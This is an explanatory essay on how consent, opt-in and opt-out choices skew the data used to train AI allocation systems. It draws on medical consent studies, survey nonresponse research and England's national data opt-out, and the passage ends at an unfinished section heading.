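# Consent and opt-out selection bias in behavioural data used to train AI

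## What is consent bias, and when does it matter for an AI?

Consent bias is the error that arises when people who let a researcher or company use their data differ from people who don't, in whatever is being measured. Medical researchers often need patients' permission to read their records, and the patients who give it may not resemble the ones who don't. Hill, Turner and colleagues (2013), in *Let's get the best quality research we can*, give "consent bias" and "participation bias" as other names for this kind of selection bias. Companies that train AI systems on their users' behaviour face the same problem.

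Consent bias matters most when an AI learns people's social preferences (how they weigh fairness and other people's outcomes against their own gain) from their behaviour and then divides something scarce among them. If the people who share their data are more generous than everyone else, the system will overestimate how generous the public is. Even a system with a good idea of fairness will misjudge need and send help to the wrong places if the sick or the poor are underrepresented in its data.

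Sharers are people whose data enter the dataset, and non-sharers are people in the same population whose data do not. The target population is everyone the AI's decisions will affect, whether or not they shared data.

### From an act to a training set

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to divide her late mother's savings among three siblings, one of whom gave up work to nurse the mother. She rejects an equal split and decides to give the carer half. The exchange is some evidence of what one person thinks is fair, but it can drop out at several points before it reaches a training set.

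She may never use the chatbot. Her opinion about the inheritance is the same, but no record of it exists, and changing the consent screen would not create one. She still belongs to the target population if her local hospital later adopts a system that the company trained on other people's chats.

Some people use a chatbot and are never asked whether their data can be used for training. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave users of Claude's consumer plans a choice about training. The change did not apply to Anthropic's products for businesses, governments and education, so the choice doesn't cover a question typed into a work account. In medical research, people who are never asked make up a large part of the missing participants. Hill and colleagues note that clinicians deny researchers access to some patients and other patients never reply, while few actively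 refuse. For their own study, they invited about 320 men to discussion groups on medical records. Of these, 85 asked for more information, 59 consented, 23 were scheduled and 19 came.

If someone asks her, the result depends on how the company treats no answer. Under opt-in, the company uses her data only if she agrees, so ignoring the question keeps her out. When sharing takes effort, even people who agree may not end up in the data. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% said they would donate their data to research. Only about a third of those who were willing finished the process, or roughly 27% of everyone. People who trusted researchers more were more likely both to agree and to finish, which is a first hint that people don't drop out at random.

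Under opt-out, the company uses her data unless she actively objects, and silence keeps her in. Chatbots mostly work this way. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six large US developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, some without offering a way to opt out. In September 2026 training by default was still the practice at most major chatbots, according to Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. Services can also move from one arrangement to the other. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, records that Claude's earlier terms allowed training only on the data of users who had switched it on, and that the new terms allowed it unless users switched it off. (The label is slightly too simple here, since Anthropic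 also required existing users to make a selection before they could carry on using the service.)

A person who usually shares their chats for training can still withhold an important one. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, chats in Claude's incognito mode stay out of training even when the user has allowed training. Someone might well use that mode to discuss a family quarrel over money.

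Finally, she may change her mind and switch the setting off. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that this keeps her chats out of future training runs, but that her data remain in runs already under way and in models already trained. Her inheritance question may therefore be used to train one model but not the next.

### From choices to an allocation rule

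An allocation rule determines how a system divides a limited resource among people. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes building one from people's views in two steps, first eliciting each person's preferences and then aggregating them into a single rule. In the simplest version, the system describes each candidate for the resource by features such as age or income, and infers from a person's choices how much weight she puts on each feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to score each candidate, and the candidates with the highest scores come first. Designers usually aggregate preferences by averaging people's weights, counting each type of person according to its share of the population. Consent bias enters at this step, because a system that sees data only from people who agreed to share it will use each type's proportion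 among those people instead.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, applied the whole procedure to kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They recruited 289 people online and showed them eight fictional patients in all 28 possible pairs, asking each time who should get the kidney. The patients differed in age, past drinking and whether they had had skin cancer. Participants chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness in 94% of the comparisons that included that patient. The researchers used these choices to estimate a weight for each type of patient, then used the weights in a simulated exchange to break ties between plans that gave the same number of transplants. They offered this as a proof of concept, and said that a real exchange would have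 to involve doctors, patients and policy-makers in setting the weights.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports on a related food-donation project in Pittsburgh, where many participants answered as many as 100 comparisons and such models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. This accuracy was measured only on people who answered, so it is not evidence about those who did not.

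### How large the error is

Write $m$ for the share of the target population whose data are missing, $S$ for the average among sharers and $N$ for the average among non-sharers. The true average is $(1-m)S + mN$. A system that sees only sharers takes $S$ for the answer, so its error is

$$S - \big[(1-m)S + mN\big] = m\,(S - N).$$

The error is the share of people missing from the data multiplied by the difference between people who share their data and people who don't. *Nonresponse Bias Analyses at the National Center for Education Statistics* (Bose, 2001) gives the same formula for surveys.

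Suppose 30% of people don't share their data, and 60% of sharers but only 40% of non-sharers would give the carer the larger part of the inheritance. The true figure is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54%, but the system learns 60%, an error of 0.3 × 20 = 6 percentage points.

A low sharing rate does not prove bias, because bias also depends on how much sharers and non-sharers differ. If 90% of people are missing but the two groups differ by only one point, the error is 0.9 points, far less than in the example where most people shared. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the share of people who failed to respond to a survey and the size of the bias. The sharing rate does limit how large the error can be, though. If 3% of people are missing, a percentage can be off by at most three points, however much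 the groups differ.

A large dataset doesn't help either. With a random sample of 100 sharers, the 95% margin of error around 60% is about ten points either way, so the range includes the true 54%. With a million sharers, the margin shrinks to a tenth of a point, but the estimate is still six points too high. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, make this argument about systems that suggest films or products. Users choose what to rate, and they tend to choose things they like or find especially good or bad. Even with a very large training set, a model that fits those ratings as well as possible still falls short of the best model for all users and items.

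Random errors cancel out as more data is collected, but a consistent difference between people who share their data and people who don't will remain. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) prove that a system can learn how a policy-maker trades off different people's welfare, within a standard family of formulas, from a manageable number of judgements, even when the judgements are noisy.

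A six-point error does not always affect the allocation. In their simulations, Freedman and colleagues found that the exact weights mattered little beyond the order in which they ranked the patients, so an error that preserved the order would do little harm there. Baharav and colleagues show that when two camps want exactly opposite weights, averaging gives the larger camp everything it wants. In that case, if a camp's true share is 54% but its share among sharers is 60%, the error changes nothing. If its true share is 46% but its share among sharers is 52%, the same six-point error reverses the whole rule.

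There is some reason to expect the milder outcome. In three real datasets of moral and allocation choices, Baharav and colleagues found that people's weights were fairly similar, and every aggregation method they tried served all the groups adequately. If people mostly agree, leaving some of them out changes little. But those datasets include only people who took part, so we can't tell from them whether everyone else agrees too.

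### Why people are missing

The formula takes the gap as given. Where the gap comes from decides whether anyone can repair it.

Sharing may be **unrelated to the preference**. For example, people may miss the pop-up or have the letter sent to an old address, whatever their views on fairness. Sharers and non-sharers then have the same average apart from chance, and the error is about zero however many people are missing. Something close to this seems to be common in opinion polling. The National Research Council describes an experiment that compared the Pew Research Center's usual five-day survey, which had a 25% response rate, with a longer and more rigorous one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven. This is good evidence that doubling the response rate often makes no difference, but weaker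 evidence that there was no bias, because half the people were missing from the better survey too.

With **selection on known traits**, sharing depends only on traits recorded for the whole population, such as age or region. Suppose half the population is young and half is old, and 90% of the young and 50% of the old share their data. In each age group, sharers and non-sharers have the same views, with 75% of the young and 33% of the old favouring the carer. Overall, 30% of people are missing, and 60% of sharers and 40% of non-sharers favour the carer, as in the example above. Here, though, the bias can be corrected by reweighting, which means counting some sharers more and others less so that the sample matches the target population on known traits. Giving young and old equal weight yields (75 + 33) / 2 = 54%, the true figure. According to the National Research Council, a 2005 US survey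 of adult education had this type of problem because women responded more often than men, and weighting by sex resolved it.

**Selection on the preference itself** occurs when, even among people with the same known traits, whether someone shares their data depends on the preference the system is trying to learn. Suppose that in every age group, 70% of people share their data, and 60% of sharers but only 40% of non-sharers favour the carer. The true level of support is 54%, but the sample gives 60%. Reweighting by age doesn't reduce this six-point error, because the sample already has the right mix of ages.

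The lasting damage consent bias does to an AI depends mainly on how much of the selection is of this last kind, and there are reasons to take it seriously. People who do volunteer work answer surveys at higher rates than people who don't, and the National Research Council reports that the difference persists within demographic groups, so conventional adjustments cannot remove it. Volunteering is much closer to a view about fair division than age or sex is, though it isn't the same thing. In software, the link can be more direct. *Differentially Private Propensity Scores for Bias Correction* (Chen, Hartmann and West, 2022) gives the example of a browser developer who counts how often people use private browsing. Users who refuse to share their data probably care more about privacy, so the developer will underestimate the use of the features those users like.

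Known traits might capture most of the difference between sharers and non-sharers, but designers can't count on it. The US education statistics agency, NCES, warns in its standard *Nonresponse Bias Analysis* that known population characteristics are often "unrelated or weakly related" to what a survey is meant to measure. Designers also can't tell from the sharers' records whether reweighting has worked, because that depends on what the non-sharers prefer.

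Even counting the people who refuse can be hard. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, measured how many websites tell AI companies not to train on their content, using a large public web crawler's lists of sites. Those lists missed about a third of the Slovak sites that had opted out, because sites that block the crawler never appear on them.

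## How do patients who consent differ from those who do not?

Researchers can rarely measure how people who withhold their data differ from those who share it, because they lack data on the first group. Medical records are a partial exception. Hospitals hold records for every patient, including those who don't consent to research, and researchers can sometimes get permission to compare basic facts such as age, sex and diagnosis across both groups. In a few studies, researchers could also see the outcome they were studying, such as death or cancer, in patients who had not consented, so they could directly calculate how that outcome differed between the two groups.

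### Differences without a pattern

*Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviews 17 studies that asked patients for permission to use their records and had data on both participants and non-participants. Of 161,604 eligible patients, 66.9% consented, with rates ranging from 36.6% to 92.9% across studies. For each of the six traits reviewed, some studies found differences between participants and non-participants, but the differences had no consistent direction or size.

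| Trait | Studies | Found no difference | Found a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 16 | 7 | Participants younger in one; no clear pattern in seven; one changed when recruitment changed |
| Sex | 14 | 6 | Women more likely to take part in two, less likely in four, mixed in two |
| Race | 6 | 2 | White patients more likely in three; rates varied among four groups in a Taiwanese study |
| Income | 7 | 4 | Varied by income in one; mixed in one; in one, education accounted for the difference |
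| Education | 6 | 2 | More educated women more likely in one; no clear pattern in three |
| Health | 6 | 0 | Participants sicker in two, healthier in three; varied with risk of death in one |

Health matters most for deciding how to divide up medical help, and it is the only trait on which every study that examined it found a difference between patients who consented and those who did not. But knowing only that a study required consent would not be enough to predict whether its patients were healthier or sicker than those who did not consent.

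The table also contains a good deal of evidence for little or no bias, since almost half the studies that compared ages found no difference, as did more than half of those that compared incomes. The differences counted are those that passed a statistical test, and in a study of thousands of patients even a trivial gap can pass. However, Kho and colleagues note that studies with high participation showed selection bias too.

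In *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Consent Procedures*, Rebers, Vermeulen and colleagues (2016) found consent bias in their trial involving leftover tissue from Dutch patients. They concluded that controlling for the bias is impossible because its direction varied across the studies in Kho's review. That seems too strong, because the variation only rules out a standard correction for every study. Researchers who have basic facts about their own non-participants can still see how those people differ and adjust for it.

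### Opt-in and opt-out

In *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023) reviewed 15 studies to see whether the consent procedure changes who ends up in the data. Thirteen of the studies used opt-in, one used opt-out and one used both. Under opt-in, 84% of the people approached consented, while 96.8% stayed in the data in the single opt-out study.

The 84% consent rate is a poor guide to what any particular project should expect. About 68% of the people it covers came from two large studies, both with favourable circumstances for seeking consent. In one, a US immunisation survey, interviewers asked parents at the end of a phone interview. In the other, patients were asked to sign a form as they registered at a hospital. Across all 13 opt-in studies, the rate ranged from 18.6% to 99%, with a median of 66%. The average rate was 56.5% for requests by post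 and 85.5% for spoken requests.

The study that used both methods is more informative because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other. Berry and colleagues (2012) wrote to Australian mothers about linking their babies' vaccination and hospital records. Of the 564 mothers in the opt-in group, 21% consented. Of the 565 in the opt-out group, only 25 objected, so 95.6% stayed in. The mothers in the two groups had similar backgrounds, so about three-quarters of them would probably have done nothing either way.

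De Man and colleagues conclude that people who consent under opt-in are more often male, better educated, richer and healthier than the population they come from. Each part of that description has thin support:

- Four opt-in studies compared men and women. One found men more likely to consent and three found no difference.
- On income, the evidence is Berry's study, in which mothers in the highest bracket were about twice as likely to consent as those in the lowest. The other study that looked found no difference.
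- Two studies found consenters better educated. In one of them, on young people in Dutch secure care, the researchers didn't know the education of 47% of the refusers, against 18% of the consenters.
- Two of four studies found non-consenters in worse health.

The claim about men has some support in the review by Hill and colleagues, where seven of twelve surveys found men more likely than women to allow a review of their records.

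There is even less evidence on opt-out. Health systems as large as the English NHS use opt-outs, but de Man and colleagues found only two studies that met their criteria. In Berry's opt-out group, the 25 mothers who objected did not differ significantly from the rest in education or income, but with so few objectors the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. In the other study, from Minnesota, objectors tended to be older. A better reason than these findings to expect less bias under opt-out is that so few people are missing, which limits how large the error can be.

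### When the missing patients change the clinical picture

The Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network collected data on patients with acute stroke at hospitals across Canada, and at first it required their consent. In 2004, its researchers reported that patients who enrolled had significantly lower death rates than those who did not, according to *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2026). Estimates of death rates among stroke patients based on the registry would therefore have been too low. The researchers thought the problem serious enough to stop their follow-up surveys, and they later switched to de-identified records that did not require written consent.

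Very ill patients may be missing from a registry for reasons other than refusal. *Variation in recruitment across sites in a consent-based clinical data registry* (Willison, Kapral and colleagues, 2006) traced what happened to eligible patients in the second half of 2002. Out of every 100, 50 enrolled, about 12 refused, and about 8 could not take part because of language or communication problems. Refusal thus accounts for only about a quarter of the missing patients. Nurses never approached the other 30, because some had died first, some had already gone home, and others could not be reached after more than three attempts.

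Part of the difference in death rates was unavoidable. A patient who died on the first night had no chance to consent, so the enrolled group would have had fewer deaths even if nobody had refused. A stroke can also take away a person's speech, which makes severe cases harder to enrol. This doesn't make the registry's figures more accurate, but it does make them weak evidence about who is willing to share.

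Even the refusals seem to depend partly on the hospital. Among patients whom nurses approached, the refusal rate was 5% at one site and 75% at another. Patients' attitudes are unlikely to vary that much between stroke wards. Willison and colleagues attribute the spread to uneven recruitment, though they have no record of why people refused. The bias also changed when the registry changed its recruitment method. Kho and colleagues report that participants in the first phase were younger than non-participants. After the change, the age difference disappeared, but women became less likely than men to take part.

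A much higher consent rate can still leave out many of the sickest patients. De Man and colleagues include a 2019 study by Elwood and colleagues of a breast cancer registry in New Zealand, where 89.6% of women with invasive cancer consented. The cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 3% of the women who consented and 13% of the rest. Including only the women who consented would lower the registry's overall figure from about 4% to 3%, but it would leave out roughly a third of the women with the most advanced disease. Here too, some of the missing women may never have received the forms, and the data don't show how many.

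Zheng and colleagues could measure the error more directly because they had permission to read the records of all men booked for a prostate biopsy at a US veterans' health system, without asking each man. Separately, researchers invited the same men to join a study that involved a blood sample and questionnaires. Of the 2,202 men having a first biopsy, 1,238 consented to that study and 964 did not. The biopsies found cancer in 58% of the men who consented and 69% of the others. The rate among all the men was 63%, so a study restricted to consenters would have underestimated it by five points. This matches the formula, with 44% of the men missing and a gap of 11 points between the groups.

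The men decided before they had their results, so a diagnosis cannot have discouraged them from consenting. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, race, year of biopsy, physical examination findings, prostate size and the level of PSA, a blood protein used to judge the risk of prostate cancer. This is the medical counterpart of selection on the preference itself, because consent was still linked to a lower rate of cancer among men who were similar on these measures.

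The size of the adjusted gap is less certain. Zheng and colleagues put the odds of cancer among men who consented at 0.41 times the odds among those who did not. When they analysed Black men and other men separately, they got 0.78 and 0.53. An overall figure would normally fall between those two, but 0.41 is lower than both. The men were also asked for blood as well as the use of their records. Fewer might have declined without that request, although Zheng and colleagues doubt that it put many off. The overall consent rate was similar to the median of 53% that they give for the studies in Kho's review.

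*Health disparities and selection bias in obtaining broad consent* (Brütting, Moser and colleagues, 2025) compared 439 patients of a German general practice who had agreed to the use of their records in future research with 4,595 other patients of the same practice. Of the consenters, 76.1% had at least one chronic condition, against 51.6% of the others. The figure for the whole practice was 54%, so using only the consenters' records would overstate the rate of chronic illness by 22 percentage points. The proportion of women was almost the same in both groups and the average ages were only two years apart, so a check on age and sex alone would not have revealed the bias.

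The practice's staff asked patients for consent at appointments. Consenters averaged 15 contacts with a doctor during the year, compared with nine for other patients, so sicker patients had more chances to say yes, and they may also have been keener to help. Nobody recorded whom the staff asked or who declined, so the study can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the procedure helps to explain why the reviews find no consistent direction in the differences between patients who consent and those who don't. Asking at a family doctor's desk favours people who are often ill, whereas on a stroke ward the people well enough to answer are more likely to be included.

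### Refusal and silence

Under opt-in, studies with similar consent rates can differ greatly in how many patients refuse and how many don't respond. *Ethical issues in implementation research* (2008) compares two studies of access to family-practice records, one American and one British. In the American study, 67% of patients consented, 25% refused and 8% didn't respond. In the British study, 61% consented, 7% refused and 32% didn't respond.

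The largest recent evidence comes from the Netherlands, where researchers can sometimes do without consent if asking for it would produce a selective sample. Radboud University Medical Center moved from opt-out to opt-in consent in January 2020. Lutomski and Manders (2024), in *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data*, followed 101,437 new patients through the change. By June 2023, 65.3% had consented, 7.9% had refused and 26.8% had not answered. Under the opt-out system, fewer than 1% had withdrawn, but an internal check had found that about nine in ten patients didn't know the hospital might reuse their data.

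Refusal and non-response were common in different groups of patients. Only 54% of patients aged 80 or over consented, mainly because 40% never answered; 6% refused, which was below average. Patients in their thirties had the highest refusal rate of any age group, at 11%. Among patients born in the Netherlands, 74% consented and 8% refused, compared with 45% and 25% of those born in Morocco and 48% and 20% of those born in Turkey. The hospital at first provided its information only in Dutch and English, so Lutomski and Manders couldn't tell how much of this difference was due to language and how much to different views about research. Men and women barely differed, which is evidence against the idea that opt-in generally over-represents men.

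Early in the project, staff tried to phone 700 patients who had not answered. They got a decision from 363, of whom 316 (87%) consented and 47 refused. Among all patients who answered during the study, 89% consented. Many of those reached by phone had missed the question or believed they had already agreed. This suggests that most patients who do not answer are willing to consent, but the process has failed to reach them. However, staff got no decision from almost half of the 700, usually because the hospital had no working phone number for them, and those patients may differ from the ones who gave a decision.

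The share of patients who answered the consent question rose from 47% in September 2020 to 73% in June 2023, after the hospital made the question more prominent and sent reminders. Refusals stayed at about 11% of those who answered. A better consent process can therefore get answers from many patients who would otherwise not respond, though a smaller group still refuses.

How much these differences distort the data depends on the question being studied. Patients aged 80 or over made up 3.9% of all patients and 3.3% of consenters, a difference that would barely move most hospital-wide averages. People born in Morocco or Turkey made up 1.1% of patients and 0.8% of consenters. That difference is also small for the hospital as a whole, but it cuts the group's share of the data by more than a quarter.

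Outright refusal is more common where the records are sensitive. Among the Dutch hospital's ten busiest departments, the fertility department had the highest refusal rate, at 17%. Lutomski and Manders think patients feared that researchers would use their eggs, sperm or embryos, which the general consent did not allow. In *The impact of requiring patient authorization*, Yawn and colleagues (1998) asked patients of a US community practice for permission to use their records. Only 3.6% of 15,997 patients refused, but the rate was highest among people visiting about mental health, injuries or eye care, and among women aged 39 or older. A study of mental illness could therefore face a higher refusal rate than the overall figure.

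Patients with a serious or long-term illness may be unusually willing to consent. When a Dutch cancer hospital introduced opt-in consent, more than 90% of patients responded and very few refused. Lutomski and Manders chose a general hospital partly to see whether the same would happen there. *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use* (2026) reports similarly high acceptance among rheumatology patients at a specialist centre. The researchers warn that this may be an upper limit, since their patients were more engaged than most and ordinary clinics may not have time to explain the form as fully.

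### Survey members and linked records

Survey researchers sometimes ask people who have answered a questionnaire for permission to attach official records to their answers (record linkage). They can compare those who consent with those who refuse in more detail than a hospital usually can, because they have questionnaire answers from both groups. But everyone in the comparison agreed to take the survey, so the least cooperative part of the population is missing from both groups.

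Whether people consent depends partly on which records researchers ask for. *Exploring attitudes and variation by sociodemographic factors in consent* (2024) compiles consent rates of 57% to 79% from long-running British studies that asked to link people's tax or benefit records. People agree to this less often than to linking their health or school records. A dataset built from linked tax records could therefore leave out different people than one built from linked health records, even if both began with the same survey.

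One Canadian comparison found very little bias. *Validation of influenza vaccination status using health administrative databases* (2025) used an Ontario health survey in which 77.5% of respondents allowed linkage. Of all respondents, 42.6% reported a flu vaccination, compared with 41.4% of those in the linked sample. The proportions with a regular doctor were 93.1% and 93.2%. An error of about one point would be harmless for most purposes. Taken at face value, the vaccination figures imply a rate of about 47% among people who refused linkage, so the two groups may have differed by about five points. The bias in the linked sample was small because fewer than a quarter refused. The researchers note that they could check only two traits.

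### Views on fairness

A medical record or a short form can include a patient's illness, income, education, age and ethnicity. These matter to any system that estimates who needs help, and the German and American studies show that the estimate can be too high or too low. But none of these studies compared how consenters and refusers would divide something scarce. Hospitals have no reason to record patients' views on such questions, such as whether a daughter who gave up work to nurse her mother should inherit more.

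The motives people give for sharing their records suggest that concern for others is part of why they consent. If so, consenters may well be more generous than refusers. In discussion groups that Hill and colleagues ran, all 19 men said they would let researchers see their records, one of them "if it was going to benefit somebody else". Asked whether researchers should be able to use records without permission, the men split about equally between those who put the public benefit first and those who thought it was only courteous to ask. The groups can't show whether consenters are more generous, because all the men had volunteered to attend and there were no refusers to compare them with.

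## Can a small opt-out rate distort the results?

England's national data opt-out removes about one patient in eighteen from the records used for research. The basic error formula sets a low limit on how wrong a national average can be when so few people are missing. That limit doesn't apply to figures for small groups or to estimates of how one condition relates to another, and a model that predicts illness depends on both.

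The opt-out, which began in May 2018, lets patients tell the health service not to share confidential information about them for anything beyond their own care, mostly research and planning. It doesn't cover anonymous information. A separate GP data opt-out keeps the records held by a patient's family doctor out of national collections.

### Who opts out

In May 2021 the government announced a plan to gather GP records from across England into one database. Campaigners urged patients to opt out before a deadline in late June. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) used published NHS counts to examine who opted out. In one month 1.34 million people did so, raising the opt-out rate from 2.77% to 4.97% of patients registered with a GP. The rate then levelled off and was 5.40% in January 2024.

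The official source for the current rate is NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard*, which divides the number of people with an opt-out by the number registered at GP practices. The latest reading from it comes from a campaign group for the confidentiality of NHS records. medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* gives 5.6% for March 2025, or 3.46 million people, and the same figure for that October. (The note also gives 5.36% in one place, a difference too small to matter here.)

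The rate has probably risen slightly since. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a letter to MPs from James Frith, the minister for health innovation, who counted about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months, an increase of roughly a tenth of a percentage point. He attributed the rise to media interest and worried that mistrust of Palantir, the American company behind the NHS's new data platform, would make patients less willing to share their data. Frith also said the rate was below 1% before the 2021 surge, but it was 2.77% in the NHS counts.

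People who opt out differ somewhat from those who don't. Tazare and colleagues found that, at the end of June 2021, 5.53% of women had opted out, compared with 4.41% of men. The rate was highest among people in their thirties, at 6.37%, and lowest among children under ten, at 1.38%. Rates differed much more between places than between age groups. In Doncaster, 2.31% of patients had opted out, compared with 11.35% in Oldham.

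Some of the local variation may have little to do with patients' attitudes. Tazare and colleagues cite an analysis of 2017 data suggesting that a few GP practices were opting patients out by default. medConfidential reports that fewer than ten practices account for 10% of all GP data opt-outs in England. It suspects that some of them treat the question as one staff must answer when a patient registers, and opt the patient out to be safe.

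Sources disagree about whether opt-out rates vary with deprivation. Tazare and colleagues compared the rates of 6,570 practices with local deprivation and found no clear link. Hutchings (2023), in *Questions of trust?*, compared areas grouped by deprivation two years later and found rates about a third higher in the least deprived than in the most deprived. Both findings can be right, since a modest difference in averages is easy to miss when rates vary widely across thousands of practices. Either way, the effect on the make-up of the data is tiny. If 4.6% of people in the most deprived tenth of England opted out, against 5.4% nationally, that tenth would supply about 10.1% of the remaining records instead of 10%.

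### What it does to an average

Suppose a trait is 20 percentage points more common among people who stay in the data than among people who opt out. This is a large gap, nearly twice the 11-point difference in cancer rates between consenting and non-consenting men in the US biopsy study. With 5.6% of patients missing, the measured rate would be too high by 0.056 × 20 = 1.1 points. In Oldham, where 11.35% are missing, it would be too high by 2.3 points.

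An error of that size is harmless for most purposes, but it can reverse a close decision. If 50.5% of the patients in the data would give the next free appointment to the sickest person, and 49.5% to whoever has waited longest, a 20-point gap would put true support for treating the sickest first at 49.4%.

Opt-outs can also distort comparisons between places. Suppose that in both Doncaster and Oldham, 30% of the patients in the data need a service, as do 50% of those who opted out. True need is then 30.5% in Doncaster and 32.3% in Oldham, because a larger share of patients opted out in Oldham. A system that divided money by recorded need would treat the towns alike and miss about 1,800 more people in need per 100,000 in Oldham than in Doncaster.

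The national opt-out rate is a poor guide to how much opt-outs distort the results for a small group. If 30% of a community of 100,000 people opted out, the national rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. But if those people differed from the rest of the community by 20 points on some measure, the community's average would be wrong by six points. This is hard to rule out from the published figures, which break opt-outs down by age, sex, area and deprivation but not by ethnicity or illness. The 2017 analysis found higher opt-out rates among Black people than among White or Asian people, and Tazare and colleagues could not check whether this was still true.

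For rare conditions, an error that is small in percentage points can leave out a large share of patients. Say a disease affects one in 1,000 people in the data and five in 1,000 of those who opted out. If the true overall rate is 1.22 per 1,000, the data understate it by only about 0.02 percentage points, but a service planned from the data would have 18% too few places.

Opt-outs also make studies smaller, even when they are random. Tazare and colleagues give the example of a study of ten million adults, designed to detect a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With everyone included, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If 5% of people opt out at random, the chance falls to 78%, and if 20% do, it falls to 71%. At England's current opt-out rate, then, the loss of participants is a minor problem.

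### A link that isn't there

An AI that predicts illness learns mostly from associations, such as whether people with one diagnosis are more likely to get another. Tazare and colleagues simulated how opt-outs could create a false association. They generated ten million imaginary people and gave 10% of them anxiety and 1% a cancer, both at random, so the two conditions were unrelated. They then removed people who opted out and looked for a link among the rest.

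The study measured the link with the odds ratio, which is the odds of having the cancer among people with anxiety divided by the odds among people without it. A value of 1 means no link. With nobody missing, the simulation gave 0.9996, with a margin of error of about 0.02. When opting out depended on only one of the two conditions, the estimate became less precise but stayed unbiased.

The algebra explains why. Write $s_{11}$ for the share of people with both conditions who stay in the data, $s_{10}$ for those with anxiety only, $s_{01}$ for those with cancer only and $s_{00}$ for those with neither. Opt-outs shrink each of the four groups by its own share, so

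$$\text{observed odds ratio} = \text{true odds ratio} \times \frac{s_{11}\,s_{00}}{s_{10}\,s_{01}}.$$

The fraction equals 1 whenever cancer reduces the chance of staying by the same proportion in people with anxiety as in people without it. A false association therefore requires that opting out is linked to both conditions and that their combined effect on the chance of staying differs from the product of their separate effects. Tazare and colleagues write at one point that a link between opting out and either condition may be enough, but their own simulation contradicts this.

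The table applies the formula to some invented staying rates, with a true odds ratio of 1 throughout.

| How opting out works | Neither stays | Anxiety only stays | Cancer only stays | Both stays | Observed odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only anxiety matters | 95% | 90% | 95% | 90% | 1.00 |
| Each condition cuts the chance of staying by the same proportion | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85.3% | 1.00 |
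| Each condition doubles the chance of opting out | 95% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 0.94 |
| People with both stay as often as people with neither | 95% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 1.11 |

When anxiety and cancer each double the chance of opting out, anxiety appears to protect slightly against cancer. A system that used this pattern to decide whom to screen would wrongly give anxious patients lower priority. If people with both conditions are unusually likely to stay in the dataset, anxiety falsely appears to raise the risk of cancer.

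The overall opt-out rate is about 5.5% in every row, so it can't be used to detect the bias. Only 10,000 of the ten million people have both conditions. If about 2,000 of them opt out instead of about 1,500, the odds ratio falls from 1 (no link) to 0.94, creating a false link. In a dataset this large, that difference is well outside the margin of error and would look like a real finding.

The example is less alarming because a cancer that affects 1% of people is not very rare, and because the staying rates are guesses. If the cancer affected one person in 100,000, only about ten people in the whole dataset would have both conditions, and random variation would be much larger than a 6% distortion. As for the staying rates, Tazare and colleagues cite survey evidence linking experience of poor mental health with more willingness to share data, but Yawn's American study found that patients visiting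 about mental health were among the most likely to refuse. The simulation shows that a small opt-out rate can create a false association, but not that England's opt-out rate has done so.

### Has anyone seen the damage?

medConfidential argues that the harm from opt-outs is "always hypothetical". Its note points out that England's cancer registry predicted disaster from the national opt-out and is still running. During the pandemic, the NHS built a research dataset from GP records that left out patients with a GP data opt-out, and used it to help decide who should get Covid boosters. If the missing patients had made a material difference, medConfidential reasons, researchers would have announced it loudly. The group also suspects that projects which look for damage and find none rarely publish the result.

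Tazare and colleagues cite studies which found that a large British research database, which excludes people who have opted out, still broadly matched the population in age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity in May 2021 and earlier. They accept that opt-outs had done little to change its overall representativeness by then. But those checks predate most of the 2021 surge in opt-outs, and a database can match the population on all four traits while missing people with a particular illness or opinion.

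The pandemic dataset is weaker evidence than it seems. It applied only the GP data opt-out, which covers 3.3% of patients, so it can't show that the larger national opt-out leaves results unbiased. A registry that is missing some patients also still produces figures that look normal. Tazare and colleagues pointed out, before medConfidential wrote its note, that checking for bias requires the very records patients have withheld. In a plain-language account, Tazare and Strongman compare the problem to a jigsaw with a missing section that nobody can identify.

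The opt-out rate alone limits the error in simple averages to 5.6 points, so Tazare and colleagues are too pessimistic about these averages when they conclude that researchers can neither measure the effect nor correct it adequately. medConfidential has the stronger argument for national averages, but its evidence doesn't cover small groups or associations between conditions. The limit is loose for these, and Tazare and colleagues are right that the available data aren't enough to settle the question.

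The NHS could find out much more than outside researchers can. The national opt-out was not applied to the pandemic dataset, so the dataset holds GP records for people who had set only that opt-out, at least 1.4 million based on the March 2025 totals. If analysts were allowed to use the records for this purpose, they could run the same study with and without these patients and see whether the answer changed. Whether they should be allowed to is a separate ethical question.

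### People who think they have opted out

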